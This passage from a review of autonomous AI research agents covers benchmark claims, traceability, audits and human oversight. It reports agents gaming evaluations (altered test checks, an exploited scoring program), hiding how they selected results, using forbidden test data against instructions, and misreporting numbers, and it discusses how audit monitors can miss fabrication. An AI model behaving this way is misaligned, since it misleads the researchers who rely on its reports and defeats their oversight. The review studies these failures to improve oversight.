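| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |
| TK6 (not leukemia, for comparison) | 180 |

The drug was 18 times as potent against KG-1a cells as against the comparison cells, which is promising for that subtype. But it was less potent against HL-60 and MOLM-13 cells than against the comparison cells. Gottweis and colleagues conclude that the drug may work best against primitive, stem-like leukemia cells, but stress that such experiments are only a first check before animal and clinical studies.

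Experts chose which drugs to test, so the success rates reflect their choices as well as the system's. It is hard to know how many of the 30 suggestions would have worked, or how well the experts would have done with a list of their own. Expert selection is less of a concern in another test, in which researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance genes, spread among so many species of bacteria. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that they use the tails of different viruses. The researchers had already found this in experiments but had not yet published it.

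The system relies on open-access literature and has little access to negative results, so it may propose ideas that other laboratories have already tried without success. The people who run the experiments check these ideas, and each experiment may take them weeks.

### ScientistTwo and the published number as a check

Machine learning methods are easier to test, because a new method can be compared with a published result on the same benchmark. ScientistTwo, a Google system that relies on this comparison, was given 107 problems from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026, along with the papers' code.

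ScientistTwo first lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes ideas for overcoming them and sorts the ideas by novelty. A coding agent then reproduces the paper's main experiments on a small part of the benchmark to give the system its own baseline. The system tries the most novel ideas on the same part, drops those that do much worse than the baseline and adjusts those that show some promise. Ideas that consistently beat the baseline move to the full benchmark, where they have to beat the original published result.

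In later rounds, the system tries new versions of earlier ideas, based on what worked and what failed, along with untried ideas from the first list. When it has enough successes, it selects the best one and runs ablations. If a component turns out to be useless or harmful, the system revises the method and keeps the revision only if the results improve. It then drafts the paper with PaperOrchestra and runs more experiments in response to a simulated review. If no idea succeeds, it doesn't write a paper. The whole process takes two to three days and costs $3,765 on average.

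ScientistTwo beat the published result on 86 of the 107 problems, or 80%. Among these successes, the average gain was 25.2% but the median was only 7.7%, so a minority of very large gains accounts for much of the average. The gains averaged 13.9% for the 33 successes on NeurIPS papers and 3.8% for the four on ICLR papers, which implies about 35% for the 49 on ICML papers. Counting each of the 21 failures as no gain lowers the overall average to about 20%.

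An average of relative gains is hard to interpret because each gain depends on how the paper measures success. In the schedule project, raising accuracy from 91.2% to 91.8% is a relative gain of 0.7%. The same change lowers the error rate from 8.8% to 8.2%, which is a relative gain of 6.8%, about ten times as large.

One example of a win is a ScientistTwo showcase method that forecasts time series, such as electricity use or the weather, using similar stretches of past data. Across seven data sets, its average squared error was 2.5% lower than that of the best earlier method, and its average absolute error was 0.2% lower. On the electricity data, the earlier method was better on both measures. The improvement may be useful, but it is hard to judge without seeing the spread across seeds.

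Beating a published score shows that a program can do better on that benchmark. The developers' integrity audit supports this, since the reported scores in all 49 audited papers were reproducible. It is harder to say why the score is higher.

One possible reason is that the two numbers come from different conditions. Suppose a paper reports 91.0% for the usual training schedule, but the same code reaches 91.5% on newer software. A new schedule that scores 91.8% on the newer software beats the published number by 0.8 points but the old schedule by only 0.3. ScientistTwo partly guards against this by comparing with a reproduced baseline on part of the benchmark, but its comparison on the full benchmark uses the original result. *Scientist World* (2026), which turns papers into test environments for research agents, is stricter and measures every gain against a faithfully reproduced result.

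Selection can also inflate the gains, because ScientistTwo tries many ideas on the full benchmark, picks the best and keeps revising it as long as its benchmark results improve. Human researchers often do the same, but a system that works around the clock can do it much more.

The original authors may also have missed easy gains. AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve existing code, gained 7.2% on average on the four ICLR papers that it and ScientistTwo both improved, while ScientistTwo gained 3.8%. According to ScientistTwo's developers, all of AutoSOTA's changes to the ICLR papers were configuration edits of at most a few lines, with no new component in the method. They present this as evidence that their system is more inventive, and it may well be. But this also means that someone can beat a paper accepted at a leading conference without having a new idea. On the NeurIPS papers, ScientistTwo's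 average gain was larger than AutoSOTA's, 13.9% against 8.5%, which is harder to explain by settings alone.

A fairer comparison would give the old method the same tuning budget as the new one, two to three days and $3,765. If the new method still performed better, that would be much better evidence for the new idea.

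## Traceability: linking each claim to its evidence

A reader who doubts a gain like ScientistTwo's has to find out where it came from. Traceability is the property that a reader can follow a claim back to the publication, log or run it rests on. A research paper contains several kinds of claim, which need different links:

- A publication link leads from a statement about earlier work to the publication that supports it.
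- A number link leads from a reported number to the result file that contains it, or to the values behind a calculation.
- A method link leads from the description of a method to the code and settings that ran.
- A decision link leads from a choice, such as the data set or the number of seeds, to the record of why somebody made it.

### One sentence, four links

Suppose the schedule paper also covers a test on a harder image set. The abstract includes "accuracy rose from 71.2 to 73.0 over three seeds" next to a citation for the standard schedule.

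The publication link leads to the cited paper, where the reader can look up the standard schedule. If that schedule has no warm-up, the baseline is not the cited method.

The number link leads to two result files with three accuracies each. The baseline scored 71.0, 71.2 and 71.4, which average 71.2. The new schedule scored 72.1, 72.4 and 73.0, which average 72.5. The writer reported the new schedule's best seed as if it were the mean, so the correct gain is 1.3 points instead of 1.8.

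The method link leads to the training script and the configuration files. According to the method section, both schedules train for the same number of steps, but the baseline's configuration file contains the typo that cut its training short. A reader could not find this error by following the number link, because the shortened runs did average 71.2.

The decision link leads to the agent's record of its choices. Suppose the agent tested the schedule on four image datasets and picked this one for the abstract because it was the only one with a clear gain. The sentence would mislead even if the citation, numbers and method description were all correct.

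The four links don't catch every error. For example, the picture set, as supplied, might have included copies of many test pictures among its training pictures. A network could then score well by memorizing, and the new schedule may only help it memorize better. Somebody would have to examine the pictures to find out.

Similar errors occur in real systems. In the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) reported that tests of Agent Laboratory and the template-free AI Scientist found four problems: unsuitable benchmarks, leaks of test data into training, misused metrics and selection of results after the fact. A decision record could expose the unsuitable benchmarks and the selection of results. A method link could expose a leak that the agent's code caused, but not one that was already in the data.

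### Following a number back

Data-to-paper, a system that turns an annotated data set into a manuscript, has the most complete links between numbers and their sources. As described in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes the analysis code. The platform runs the code, saves the output files, and records which lines produced each file and which file went into each table.

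Before the model writes the results section, the platform gives every number in the material a label. The model must attach the matching label to each number it uses, and a program rejects the text if a label is missing or doesn't match. If the model needs a number that isn't in the output, it supplies a formula and an explanation. In the schedule paper, the gain of 1.8 points would be 73.0 − 71.2, with a note such as "difference in accuracy". A reader can click from the number to the note, then to the table, the output file and the lines of code. If a value is missing, the model must write "[unknown]", and the platform abandons the whole run.

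This makes it hard for the model to invent a number, but does less to stop it from misdescribing a real one, because the program compares values and labels without interpreting the sentence. For example, the best seed's result of 73.0 would have a valid link even if the text called it a mean.

Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers that AI agents had written about open research problems. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

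Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the description of the result in the files. It tests nearby decoy numbers to guard against chance matches. Human annotators agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 claims it certified. However, it certified only 23% of all the claims, and the annotators could trace most of the rest. A missing certificate is therefore a reason for a person to check the claim, but only weak evidence that the number is wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognized more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

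Such a check can also miss errors if its tolerance is too wide. ScientistOne, a research-to-paper agent from Google, attaches a log line to each sentence that contains a number. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) reports that 627 of 639 numerical claims matched their log lines, and that most of the 12 failures were false alarms. But the check accepts differences of up to 5%. The schedule paper's results of 73.0 and 71.2 are only 2.5% apart, so a sentence about the new schedule could point to the baseline's result and pass.

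### From evidence to paper in The Agentic Scientist

The Agentic Scientist relies on both ordinary software and a second agent. Before the writing starts, it merges its workers' results and puts them in a separate workspace with the raw files. The workspace also holds a summary of what the agents learned, but the writing agent may use that summary only to interpret results. Every quantitative claim must be traceable to the merged results or the raw files, so a mistake in the summary shouldn't end up as a number in the paper.

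The writing agent produces the manuscript along with a claim-to-source map, which pairs claims with their evidence, and a list of the figures' sources. Automatic checks then test whether the links are in place and whether the paper is complete, compiles and fits the page limit. These checks can't determine whether "significantly better" is a fair description of a small difference, so in every round an audit agent looks for numbers, comparisons and conclusions that overstate or contradict the evidence. It works on a read-only copy of the workspace so that it cannot make a claim true by editing the data. The writing agent receives the failures and revises the text.

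People still found errors in a paper that Lange and colleagues prepared with a development version of the system. ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted the paper, which extends a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method for working out how to adjust the weights. The researchers weakened a claim that their method "significantly exceeds" a standard one, saying instead that it performs on par. They also removed several citations that didn't support the text and added missing ones, including the original source of the training method.

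Before submission, they inserted 664 words into the generated draft and deleted 405, or 17.5% and 10.7% of the draft's length. Some of those changes only improved the style, so the figures overstate the number of errors. The development version may also have lacked some of the later checks. Still, the overstated comparison and the unsupported citations are errors of judgment, and detecting those is harder to automate than detecting a missing link.

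### Auditing the finished paper

Each system has its own kind of links, which makes comparisons between systems difficult. Meng and colleagues designed an audit that needs only the finished paper, its code and its reference list. It consists of four checks:

1. The auditors run the submitted code on the task's official scoring program and compare the result with the score in the paper.
2. Language models read the code for violations of the task's rules, such as answers written directly into the program, and decide by majority vote.
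3. Software looks up each reference in scholarly databases, and a language model examines near matches.
4. Language models compare the method section with the code and again vote.

Meng and colleagues applied the audit to 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems. The papers covered five computer systems problems, such as scheduling database transactions.

| System | Scores that match | Papers that break rules | Invented references | Methods that match the code |
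|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, template-free | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The first column covers only 12 papers per system because scores on one problem depend on the hardware. The AI Scientist's results for rules and methods are not comparable with the others, because its design suited these tasks poorly and Meng and colleagues had to rewrite many of its instructions. They adapted all four competing systems themselves and acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results.

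One paper from The AI Scientist reported a score of 25.39 for a program that scores 22.79. The reported score came from an ablation of a different version. Four of the system's seven score failures were misattributions of this type, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found often.

A paper from AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had used an internal measure, compared it fairly with a baseline on the same measure and drawn reasonable conclusions, so someone reading only the manuscript might not have noticed the mismatch. Another AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the correct one but described an algorithm that the code didn't contain.

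The checks also have gaps. The reference check establishes that a publication exists, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it. The score check allows a difference of at least 1%, and more if the scoring program is noisy. In the schedule paper, the best seed's 73.0 differs from the true mean of 72.5 by 0.7%, so that score would pass. One of ScientistOne's own papers exploited a weakness in a scoring program, but it counts as clean because only one of the five language-model judges flagged the exploit. Meng and colleagues checked every flagged score, rule violation and reference by hand, but they did not estimate how many failures the audit missed, and they expect the true failure rates to be higher.

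### ScientistTwo's perfect results

*ScientistTwo* reports an audit with the same four checks. The system also has three repair steps of its own. One discards solutions that break the rules. Another searches for each reference and corrects the ones that don't exist. In the last, a coding agent compares the code with the manuscript, and the writing agent corrects the method section. The developers switched the repairs on one after another for the papers that started from ICML work:

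| Repairs in use | Scores that match | Papers that break rules | Invented references | Methods that match the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 19 of 1,840 | 39 of 50 |
| Rules | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 19 of 1,817 | 38 of 49 |
| Rules and references | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 1,814 | 38 of 49 |
| All three | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 1,814 | 49 of 49 |

Before the last repair, 11 of the 49 papers described a method that differed from the one in the code, although every score was reproducible. A reader who reran the code would have got the reported score but might have misunderstood which method produced it.

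The final row needs some caution because ScientistTwo's developers ran the audit themselves, and four of the seven also worked on ScientistOne, where the audit comes from. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) had presented that system and the audit together as a single Google project. ScientistTwo also looks for and repairs the same faults that the audit checks for, so a perfect result partly means that the system had already fixed what this kind of check can find. An audit by an outside group using different checks would provide better evidence.

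The published sample reports, which read as if an AI agent wrote them, help show what passing an audit means. They cover a method for recognizing pictures unlike those in the training set. The auditor reran the main program and got exactly the reported numbers. It also used the saved model to recompute the test pictures' features, in case the stored ones were fake, and found no difference. But its instructions covered only the new method's numbers, so it didn't check the baseline. An audit like this would confirm the schedule paper's 73.0 but miss the typo that lowered the 71.2.

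The same auditor found that the paper gives the combined score's parts a weight of 0.5, while the code gives the main part a weight of 1. It classified this as an acceptable simplification. That may well be right, but someone who implemented the method from the paper could get different results.

### Recording decisions

None of the four checks covers decisions. Meng and colleagues' classification has categories for citations, numbers, methods and conclusions, but none for the choices that led to an experiment. This gap is serious because an agent can mislead readers through selection alone. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Correcting for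 the selection removed most of the claimed improvement.

The Agentic Scientist partly fills the gap by recording each hypothesis before the experiment and keeping the outcome of every attempt. SCION, a system for coordinating research agents, starts from a plan that lists the objectives, stages, checkpoints and expected files. The plan also specifies how intermediate results should affect the next step (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era*). In the schedule project, such a plan could require the agent to report all four picture sets whatever the results. If the agent then dropped three of them, a reader could spot the omission by comparing the paper with the plan.

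*Paper Pilot* (2026) proposes a record of both numbers and decisions. Each reported number would link to its code version, seed, software environment, logs and a fingerprint of the data that changes if anyone alters the files. A separate log would list who approved a claim, what changed and which risks remained open. A claim without traceable support would fail the approval step. The fingerprint could show that the baseline and the new schedule used the same pictures, but it wouldn't reveal duplicates among them.

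### Correct sources and wrong conclusions

A claim can be linked to its source and still be false. Data-to-paper wrote ten papers on goals it chose itself. All their tables correctly represented the output of the analysis, but two of the papers contained fundamental mistakes. One misinterpreted a correct analysis, and the other drew unfounded conclusions about social media and party membership from a faulty one. These papers predate data-to-paper's clickable links, but in the second case the links would have led the reader to the faulty analysis. Kosmos also attaches a source to every statement, and about a fifth of the statements in its audit were wrong.

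A more detailed audit has the same limit if it only confirms that things exist, because a function can have the right name and still do the wrong calculation. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes checks that the functions named in a report are in the source files, that the settings match and that the cited papers are available. These checks found no substantive mismatch in the report they covered.

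One answer is to test the code as well as trace it. ReAgent, the audit system in *Beyond the Text* (2026), searches a repository for the code that a claim depends on and runs it. Ifargan and colleagues instead involve people earlier. Their system, data-to-paper, failed in about 90% of unsupervised runs on its hardest task, which required comparing several prediction models. In three further runs, a person added a few one-sentence comments, mostly about the code, and the papers were accurate. Three runs are a small sample, but they suggest that a person who understands the analysis can do more for accuracy than additional links would.

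Reading code doesn't catch every fault either. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), AI auditors read 81 faulty pieces of scientific code sixteen times each. They missed seven faults on every reading in one set-up and 19 in another. Some of those pieces may have been correct, because the benchmark that supplied them sometimes rejects correct solutions. The auditors also flagged some correct code.

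### When one agent writes both the claim and the log

An agent that controls both the manuscript and the result files can make them agree even when the results are fabricated. In the crudest case, the training script prints an accuracy of 73.0 without training a model. The log, the table and the abstract all match, and rerunning the script produces 73.0 again.

The designers' main solution is to keep part of the evidence outside the agent's control. Meng and colleagues use an official scoring program that the agent didn't write, which works well for problems that have one. In data-to-paper, the platform runs the code and assigns the labels, so the model can't type a result directly into a table, though it could still write code that produces a false one. *YouRA* (2026) describes a registry of recorded values as the intended source for the paper's numbers, with a separate checker that compares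 the two. This protects the numbers from later changes, but a false result that enters the registry early will look official.

In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, careless reporting seems to be a bigger problem than outright fabrication. The agents failed mostly because their papers didn't match the work they had done. Tests for hard-coded values and leaked test data almost never found any. However, a single language-model judge made these assessments and could have missed well-hidden cheating. When the researchers regraded 30 of the papers with a different judge, twice as many passed, so the absolute rates are uncertain.

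### Logs too long to read

A complete record may be of little use if nobody has time to read it, which is a real risk with a Kosmos run or a large swarm of agents.

SCION is designed to keep the main record short. The record contains the overall goal, key decisions, project branches and approved summaries, while failed attempts and detailed traces stay in the sessions of the agents that did the work. This makes the project easier to follow, but the summary of a failed branch is itself a claim that may need checking. If an agent condensed three unsuccessful picture sets into "preliminary tests were inconclusive", a reader would have to open the detailed traces to discover what was left out. The Agentic Scientist's rule that numbers must come from the underlying results protects against wrong figures in a summary, but not against omissions.

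Another answer is to concentrate checking on the most important claims. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a system that screens every paper for surface problems, sends each claim to a checker for that type of evidence, and reruns experiments according to the claim's importance and the available computing time. Each criticism points to a specific sentence, equation or line of code, so the researcher can verify it without reading the whole record. For the schedule paper, rerunning the baseline and the new schedule would have a much higher priority than checking the colours in a figure.

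Software can also keep the record in order during the work. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) proposes ledgers that tie each claim to a row of evidence, and software that stops when a check fails. Many of the planned entries in its first measurements were missing or undefined, which shows how hard this is to carry out.

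## Degrees of autonomy and the points where people intervene

The records that a research agent keeps are useful only if somebody examines them. People can also steer a project before and during the work. There are five main points where a person can act:

| Point | What a person could do in the schedule project |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Ask for work on neural network training in general, on schedules, or on the bump itself |
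| Fixing constraints | Require all schedules to train for the same number of steps, and forbid changes to the evaluation program |
| Approving each hypothesis | Turn down "a higher bump" after seeing that the first bump added nothing |
| Selecting among outputs | Submit one of ten drafts |
| Correcting the text | Change "the bump raises accuracy" to "a longer warm-up seems to help" |

Setting a constraint takes effort once, and software can then check it in every run, whereas approving hypotheses takes effort in every round. For example, a program that compared the numbers of training steps would have caught the typo in the baseline's configuration file.

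Developers tend to call a system "fully autonomous" when nobody acted at some of these points. The label rarely covers all five.

### Two papers described as autonomous

For a workshop at ICLR 2025, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers that The AI Scientist had written from the first idea to the final PDF without any human edits. People did, however, select at every stage. For each paper, they kept one idea, one experimental attempt and one write-up from these numbers:

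| Paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The three papers came from 161 ideas, 30 attempts and 37 write-ups. The researchers first checked whether an idea fitted the workshop and whether current models could carry it out. They then discarded attempts whose code failed or whose design didn't faithfully test the hypothesis. Finally, they checked the drafts for broken citations, missing figures and wrong length. For the pest paper, they also picked real-world data sets from the site Kaggle and changed the prompt to steer the system toward fields such as agriculture and public health.

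Lu and colleagues argue that the human filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with many others. This is a fair point about what the system can produce, but it doesn't show how often the system produces good papers. Reviewers scored one of the three above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and that rate reflects both the system's work and the human selection. Some of the selection was clerical, but the selectors also judged whether experiments tested their hypotheses, which is a large part of a supervisor's job.

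For one of the papers by Zochi, an agent from the company Intology, people supplied only a general research area, ways of getting around the safety training of language models. Zochi chose the direction within that area, developed the method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. In 2025, ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted the paper for its main proceedings. Intology's *zochi publishes a paper* presents this as the first time an AI system had independently passed peer review at a conference of that rank.

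The company's staff drew the figures, formatted citations and fixed small errors. They also verified all results and code over several rounds of internal review before submission. They submitted only this paper because they thought it valuable enough, and they wrote the replies to reviewers without Zochi.

The replies matter because they can change a reviewer's mind. The acceptance is good evidence that Zochi's research could pass review once people had checked and defended it. It is weaker evidence that Zochi could have passed alone, since nobody knows how reviewers would have judged the unchecked draft or Zochi's own replies. Intology says the paper's early drafts had only minor writing errors. Zochi's earlier workshop papers involved more human work. According to Lu and colleagues, people steered those experiments as well as making the figures.

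### The Error Diffusion paper at ALIFE 2026

The best-documented case of people and an agent sharing the work is the ALIFE 2026 paper that Lange and colleagues prepared with a development version of The Agentic Scientist. They present the paper as the work of human researchers using a tool.

The paper is about Error Diffusion, a biologically inspired method for training neural networks. It broadcasts one error signal to all neurons, instead of passing error information backward through the network as backpropagation does. Each connection adjusts using that signal and the activity at its two ends. Following a rule similar to Dale's principle in biology, the method also keeps excitatory and inhibitory neurons separate, so a weight never changes sign during training.

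People chose this direction, the baseline and the benchmarks, and wrote the first rubrics. One rubric banned automatic differentiation, the software technique behind backpropagation, as a hidden way of assigning errors to weights. Without this rule, an agent looking for higher accuracy could have brought backpropagation back under another name. The researchers did not count a good score as progress if the program broke a rubric.

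Within those limits, the agent extended the method from two classes to many and found several changes that made training more stable. Accuracy reached 96.7% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

The researchers also made one of the project's largest decisions partway through, when they moved the best program to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward. They prepared two sets of test environments, Brax and Craftax, and added a rubric that required the agent to keep the objective of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The agent adapted Error Diffusion to PPO and matched standard baselines on several Brax tasks, but its results were less consistent on Craftax and on Brax's Humanoid task.

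Before submission, they checked the code against the hypotheses and the tables and figures against the program's output, and added statistical analyses. They also toned down the overstated comparison with PPO, looked up every reference by hand, and corrected the citations. The draft had not cited the original work on Error Diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page, so a search of scholarly databases could easily miss it.

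The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept. The first found the work technically sound and relevant to artificial life because it examines the consequences of Dale's principle. The second liked the connection to neuroscience but wondered whether the paper belonged at a neural network conference, and asked for clearer notation and technical details. The third was positive and wanted more intuition about how the updates work and more on the baselines. ALIFE accepted the paper as a talk.

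The researchers changed more of the text after the reviews than before submission:

| Revision | Words inserted | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Generated draft to submitted paper | 664 (17.5%) | 405 (10.7%) |
| Submitted paper to final version | 1,329 (32.8%) | 630 (15.6%) |

The percentages are relative to the length of the text before each revision. They imply a final version of about 4,750 words, of which up to 42% came from the two revisions. The share could be lower because the second revision may have deleted words that the first had added.

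Much of the second revision consisted of explanations that had been requested, but it also added results, tightened claims about earlier work and replaced misleading uses of the word "gradient". It corrected the context of the Error Diffusion citation too, although people had already checked every reference. A careful human check had improved the draft a great deal but missed some mistakes.

### Control after each step, on request or between hypotheses

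Agent Laboratory has a co-pilot mode, in which a person gives feedback at the end of each subtask. In the test of this mode reported in *Agent Laboratory* (2025), each researcher guided the system through two papers, one on a topic of their own choice and one on a topic from a list of five. The researchers rated the tool and their own papers, and outside researchers compared the papers with those from the autonomous mode. Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) conclude that human involvement improved the overall quality of the research.

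The outside ratings deserve more weight, since people may be generous to papers they helped make. The tests also used o1-mini, an old model, for everything except the literature review. Some of the human feedback probably fixed faults that newer models no longer have, so the benefit today could be smaller or come from other steps.

*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system for machine learning theory with "humans on the loop", meaning that the work continues while a person watches and steps in when necessary. The researcher supplies the hypothesis, and 23 specialized agents try to turn it into a manuscript with proofs and experiments. In the developers' experience, getting from a strong idea to a solid theory paper with general tools often takes about 1,000 prompts, and their target is at most ten "steers".

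A steer is a deliberate intervention that changes the direction, constraints or scope of a run. The researcher can add files, restart the run from a chosen stage, or send a steer while the agents work. The system should stop and ask for a steer when more rounds would add little. The figure of ten is a goal rather than a measured result, because Abdelmoneum and colleagues leave a proper evaluation to later work.

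Counting steers also misses most of the checking. A steer could be a one-line message or the result of a week spent on a doubtful proof. Abdelmoneum and colleagues acknowledge that their software can guarantee a complete set of files but not correct science. People still have to judge whether a result is new, which baselines are strong enough, whether the proofs hold and what the paper is really about.

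DiscoveryAgent pauses for human input between hypotheses. In each round, agents investigate one hypothesis on their own. Then the scientist reads a summary of the findings so far, questions an audit agent that has access to the full record, and selects, edits or replaces the next hypothesis. An astronomer used the system for 16 rounds, in which it trained 190 versions of a model that estimates the distance of galaxies. The astronomer decided the direction once per round and did not have to supervise each version.

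*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) compared a steered run with an autonomous one on predicting how small changes to a protein affect its function. A machine learning scientist with experience in protein modelling guided the steered run toward learning directly from measured mutations. The steered run's predictions had a median correlation of 0.551 with the measurements, against 0.531 for the autonomous run, and were better on 134 of 217 data sets. The difference is statistically significant across data sets, but there was only one run of each kind, so part of it could be due to luck or this scientist's skill.

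People also intervened in the autonomous run. An audit agent found that the run had downloaded test data despite instructions not to, so the team went back to the end of the fifth round, tightened the restrictions and let the run continue.

Pausing for human review between hypotheses would address a weakness observed by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which tested agents working alone for up to six days. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to the paper. A supervisor could have told them to start again, although nobody has tested whether that would have rescued these projects.

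### Letting the agent formulate the question

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) goes furthest in the other direction. It separates three decisions that reports of autonomous research often mix: setting the research area, formulating a specific question and selecting which outputs to report. A person set the area in a sentence or two, the agent formulated the question, and Fujimura reported all five runs.

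The agent, OpenAI's Codex, started from newly possible technologies and looked for problems in other fields where they might help. In each run it wrote at least 12 questions this way, besides three obvious ones, and checked them for known faults, such as having an answer that follows from the definitions. It then scored the candidates, and a different model criticized the top five without seeing the scores. After the critique, the agent revised its scores if necessary and chose one question. In the last run, for example, the question was whether a new kind of satellite data helps to match wetlands with similar water conditions.

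All five runs ended with a revised paper. Once the runs had started, the agent received no research advice, only 14 fixed messages to resume after interruptions and five that relayed an AI review.

The person's few sentences seem to have had a large effect. In one development run, the instructions set the field to computer science, and none of the 15 candidate questions concerned a societal problem. Seven were about compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, apparently because the instructions limited the run's own storage. The next version of the instructions removed the field, suggested societal problems and told the agent not to take its topics from those limits. With that version, 14 of 15 candidates concerned societal problems, and the chosen study was about monitoring drinking water. Fujimura calls these observations rather than controlled comparisons because other parts of the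 instructions also changed.

The agent's choices were narrow once the area was fixed. All five runs listed the same satellite data among their technologies, and four of the five chosen studies used satellite data. A person who had seen the first two papers would probably have asked for something different.

The phrase "no research input" also applies only to the time after the start message. Before that, Fujimura had revised the instructions over 13 development runs, writing much of the supervision into them as constraints. The final version ran to about 7,300 words, not counting a separate procedure for choosing questions. Fujimura also decided to count a pilot run as one of the five runs after seeing the results of three others, and reports this as a departure from the registered plan.

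The four cases differ at every point:

| Point | The AI Scientist | Zochi | Error Diffusion paper | Self-chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Workshop theme; people kept 3 of 161 ideas | People gave a general area | People chose the method to extend | People gave a broad area |
| Constraints | People chose data sets for one paper | Zochi generated its own evaluation scripts | People wrote rubrics and later added one | Long written instructions |
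| Hypotheses | Agent | Agent | Agent, but people moved the project to a new domain | Agent |
| Outputs | People kept 3 of 37 write-ups | People submitted one paper | People submitted one paper | All five reported |
| Text | No human edits | Figures, formatting and small fixes | Substantial human edits | No human edits |

Fujimura's agent came closest to working alone, but its papers did not go through human peer review.

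Another AI agent, a model from a different company, did some of the checking that people did for the Error Diffusion paper. It reproduced the reported numbers in every first draft but still found problems of interpretation. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates. The wetland paper's abstract reported an improvement from the satellite data, although scrambled data had changed the results just as much. The agent that wrote the paper had set a rule for this situation before it saw the results, but hadn't applied it. After the review, it wrote that it had not established an effect of the satellite data.

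Across the five papers, the agent accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings in full and 11 in part. Nobody reviewed the revised versions in the same way, so it is unclear how many problems remained. The choice of questions was harder to fix. The AI reviewers rated novelty and generality low, and Fujimura thinks the system is weakest at finding a question that matters and whose answer the design doesn't determine in advance.

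### What supervision costs and what it catches

Stopping for a person's response takes up that person's time and leaves the computers idle. If a person can respond for eight hours a day and rounds finish at random times, two thirds of the rounds will finish outside those hours and wait eight hours on average. The mean wait over all rounds is then about 5.3 hours, or 85 hours in total over 16 rounds. Karpathy's autoresearch runs twelve experiments an hour, so each stop would mean about 64 fewer experiments on average. It therefore makes more sense to stop between hypotheses than between runs.

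The work of checking finished papers grows with the number of papers an agent produces. If one person needed a working day to check each of the 166 papers from FARS's first public run, checking them all would take about eight months.

People also catch different errors at each point. Constraints work well against faults that somebody has foreseen, but in the mathematical reasoning tests of The Agentic Scientist, no rubric required the evaluation to stay fixed, and some agents changed it. Approving hypotheses can stop a dull or hopeless line of work, but it won't reveal a bug in the previous round's code. Reading the text can catch an overstated claim, but not the typo in the schedule project.

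Picking the best of ten drafts by its results can even introduce an error, because chance can make the best results look better than they should, as it did for the best of the 200 schedules.

A person can also approve work without really checking it, and not only out of laziness. Queen and colleagues inserted errors into a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's runs and gave eight people an hour each to find them. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full record and an audit agent that could search it:

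| Group | Findings reported | Findings that matched an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | 21 | 1 |
| Paper, code, record and audit agent | 33 | 14 |

The people with only the paper and the code reported about five findings each, some of which may have been real faults of the original paper. But together they identified only one of the planted errors, so their approval would have been weak evidence that the paper was sound. The audit agent's measured benefit is large, but its true size is very uncertain because the study had eight participants.

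In a related test, AI auditors looked for 25 falsified claims among 50. The best auditor was much more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's record (F1 of 0.965) than with the report alone (F1 of 0.268).

Audit agents create a new risk, because a person may simply approve whatever the auditor approves. One participant avoided this by disputing a statistical error the audit agent had alleged and pointing to a figure, after which the agent withdrew the claim. Approving hypotheses carries a similar risk. The scientist usually chooses among an agent's proposals after reading an agent's summary, and a summary that leaves out a failed test will distort the choice. If a person approves 20 rounds in a row, outsiders can't tell whether all 20 were good or nobody looked closely. Planting a few errors in the summaries would be an easy way to find out.

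### The case for more autonomy

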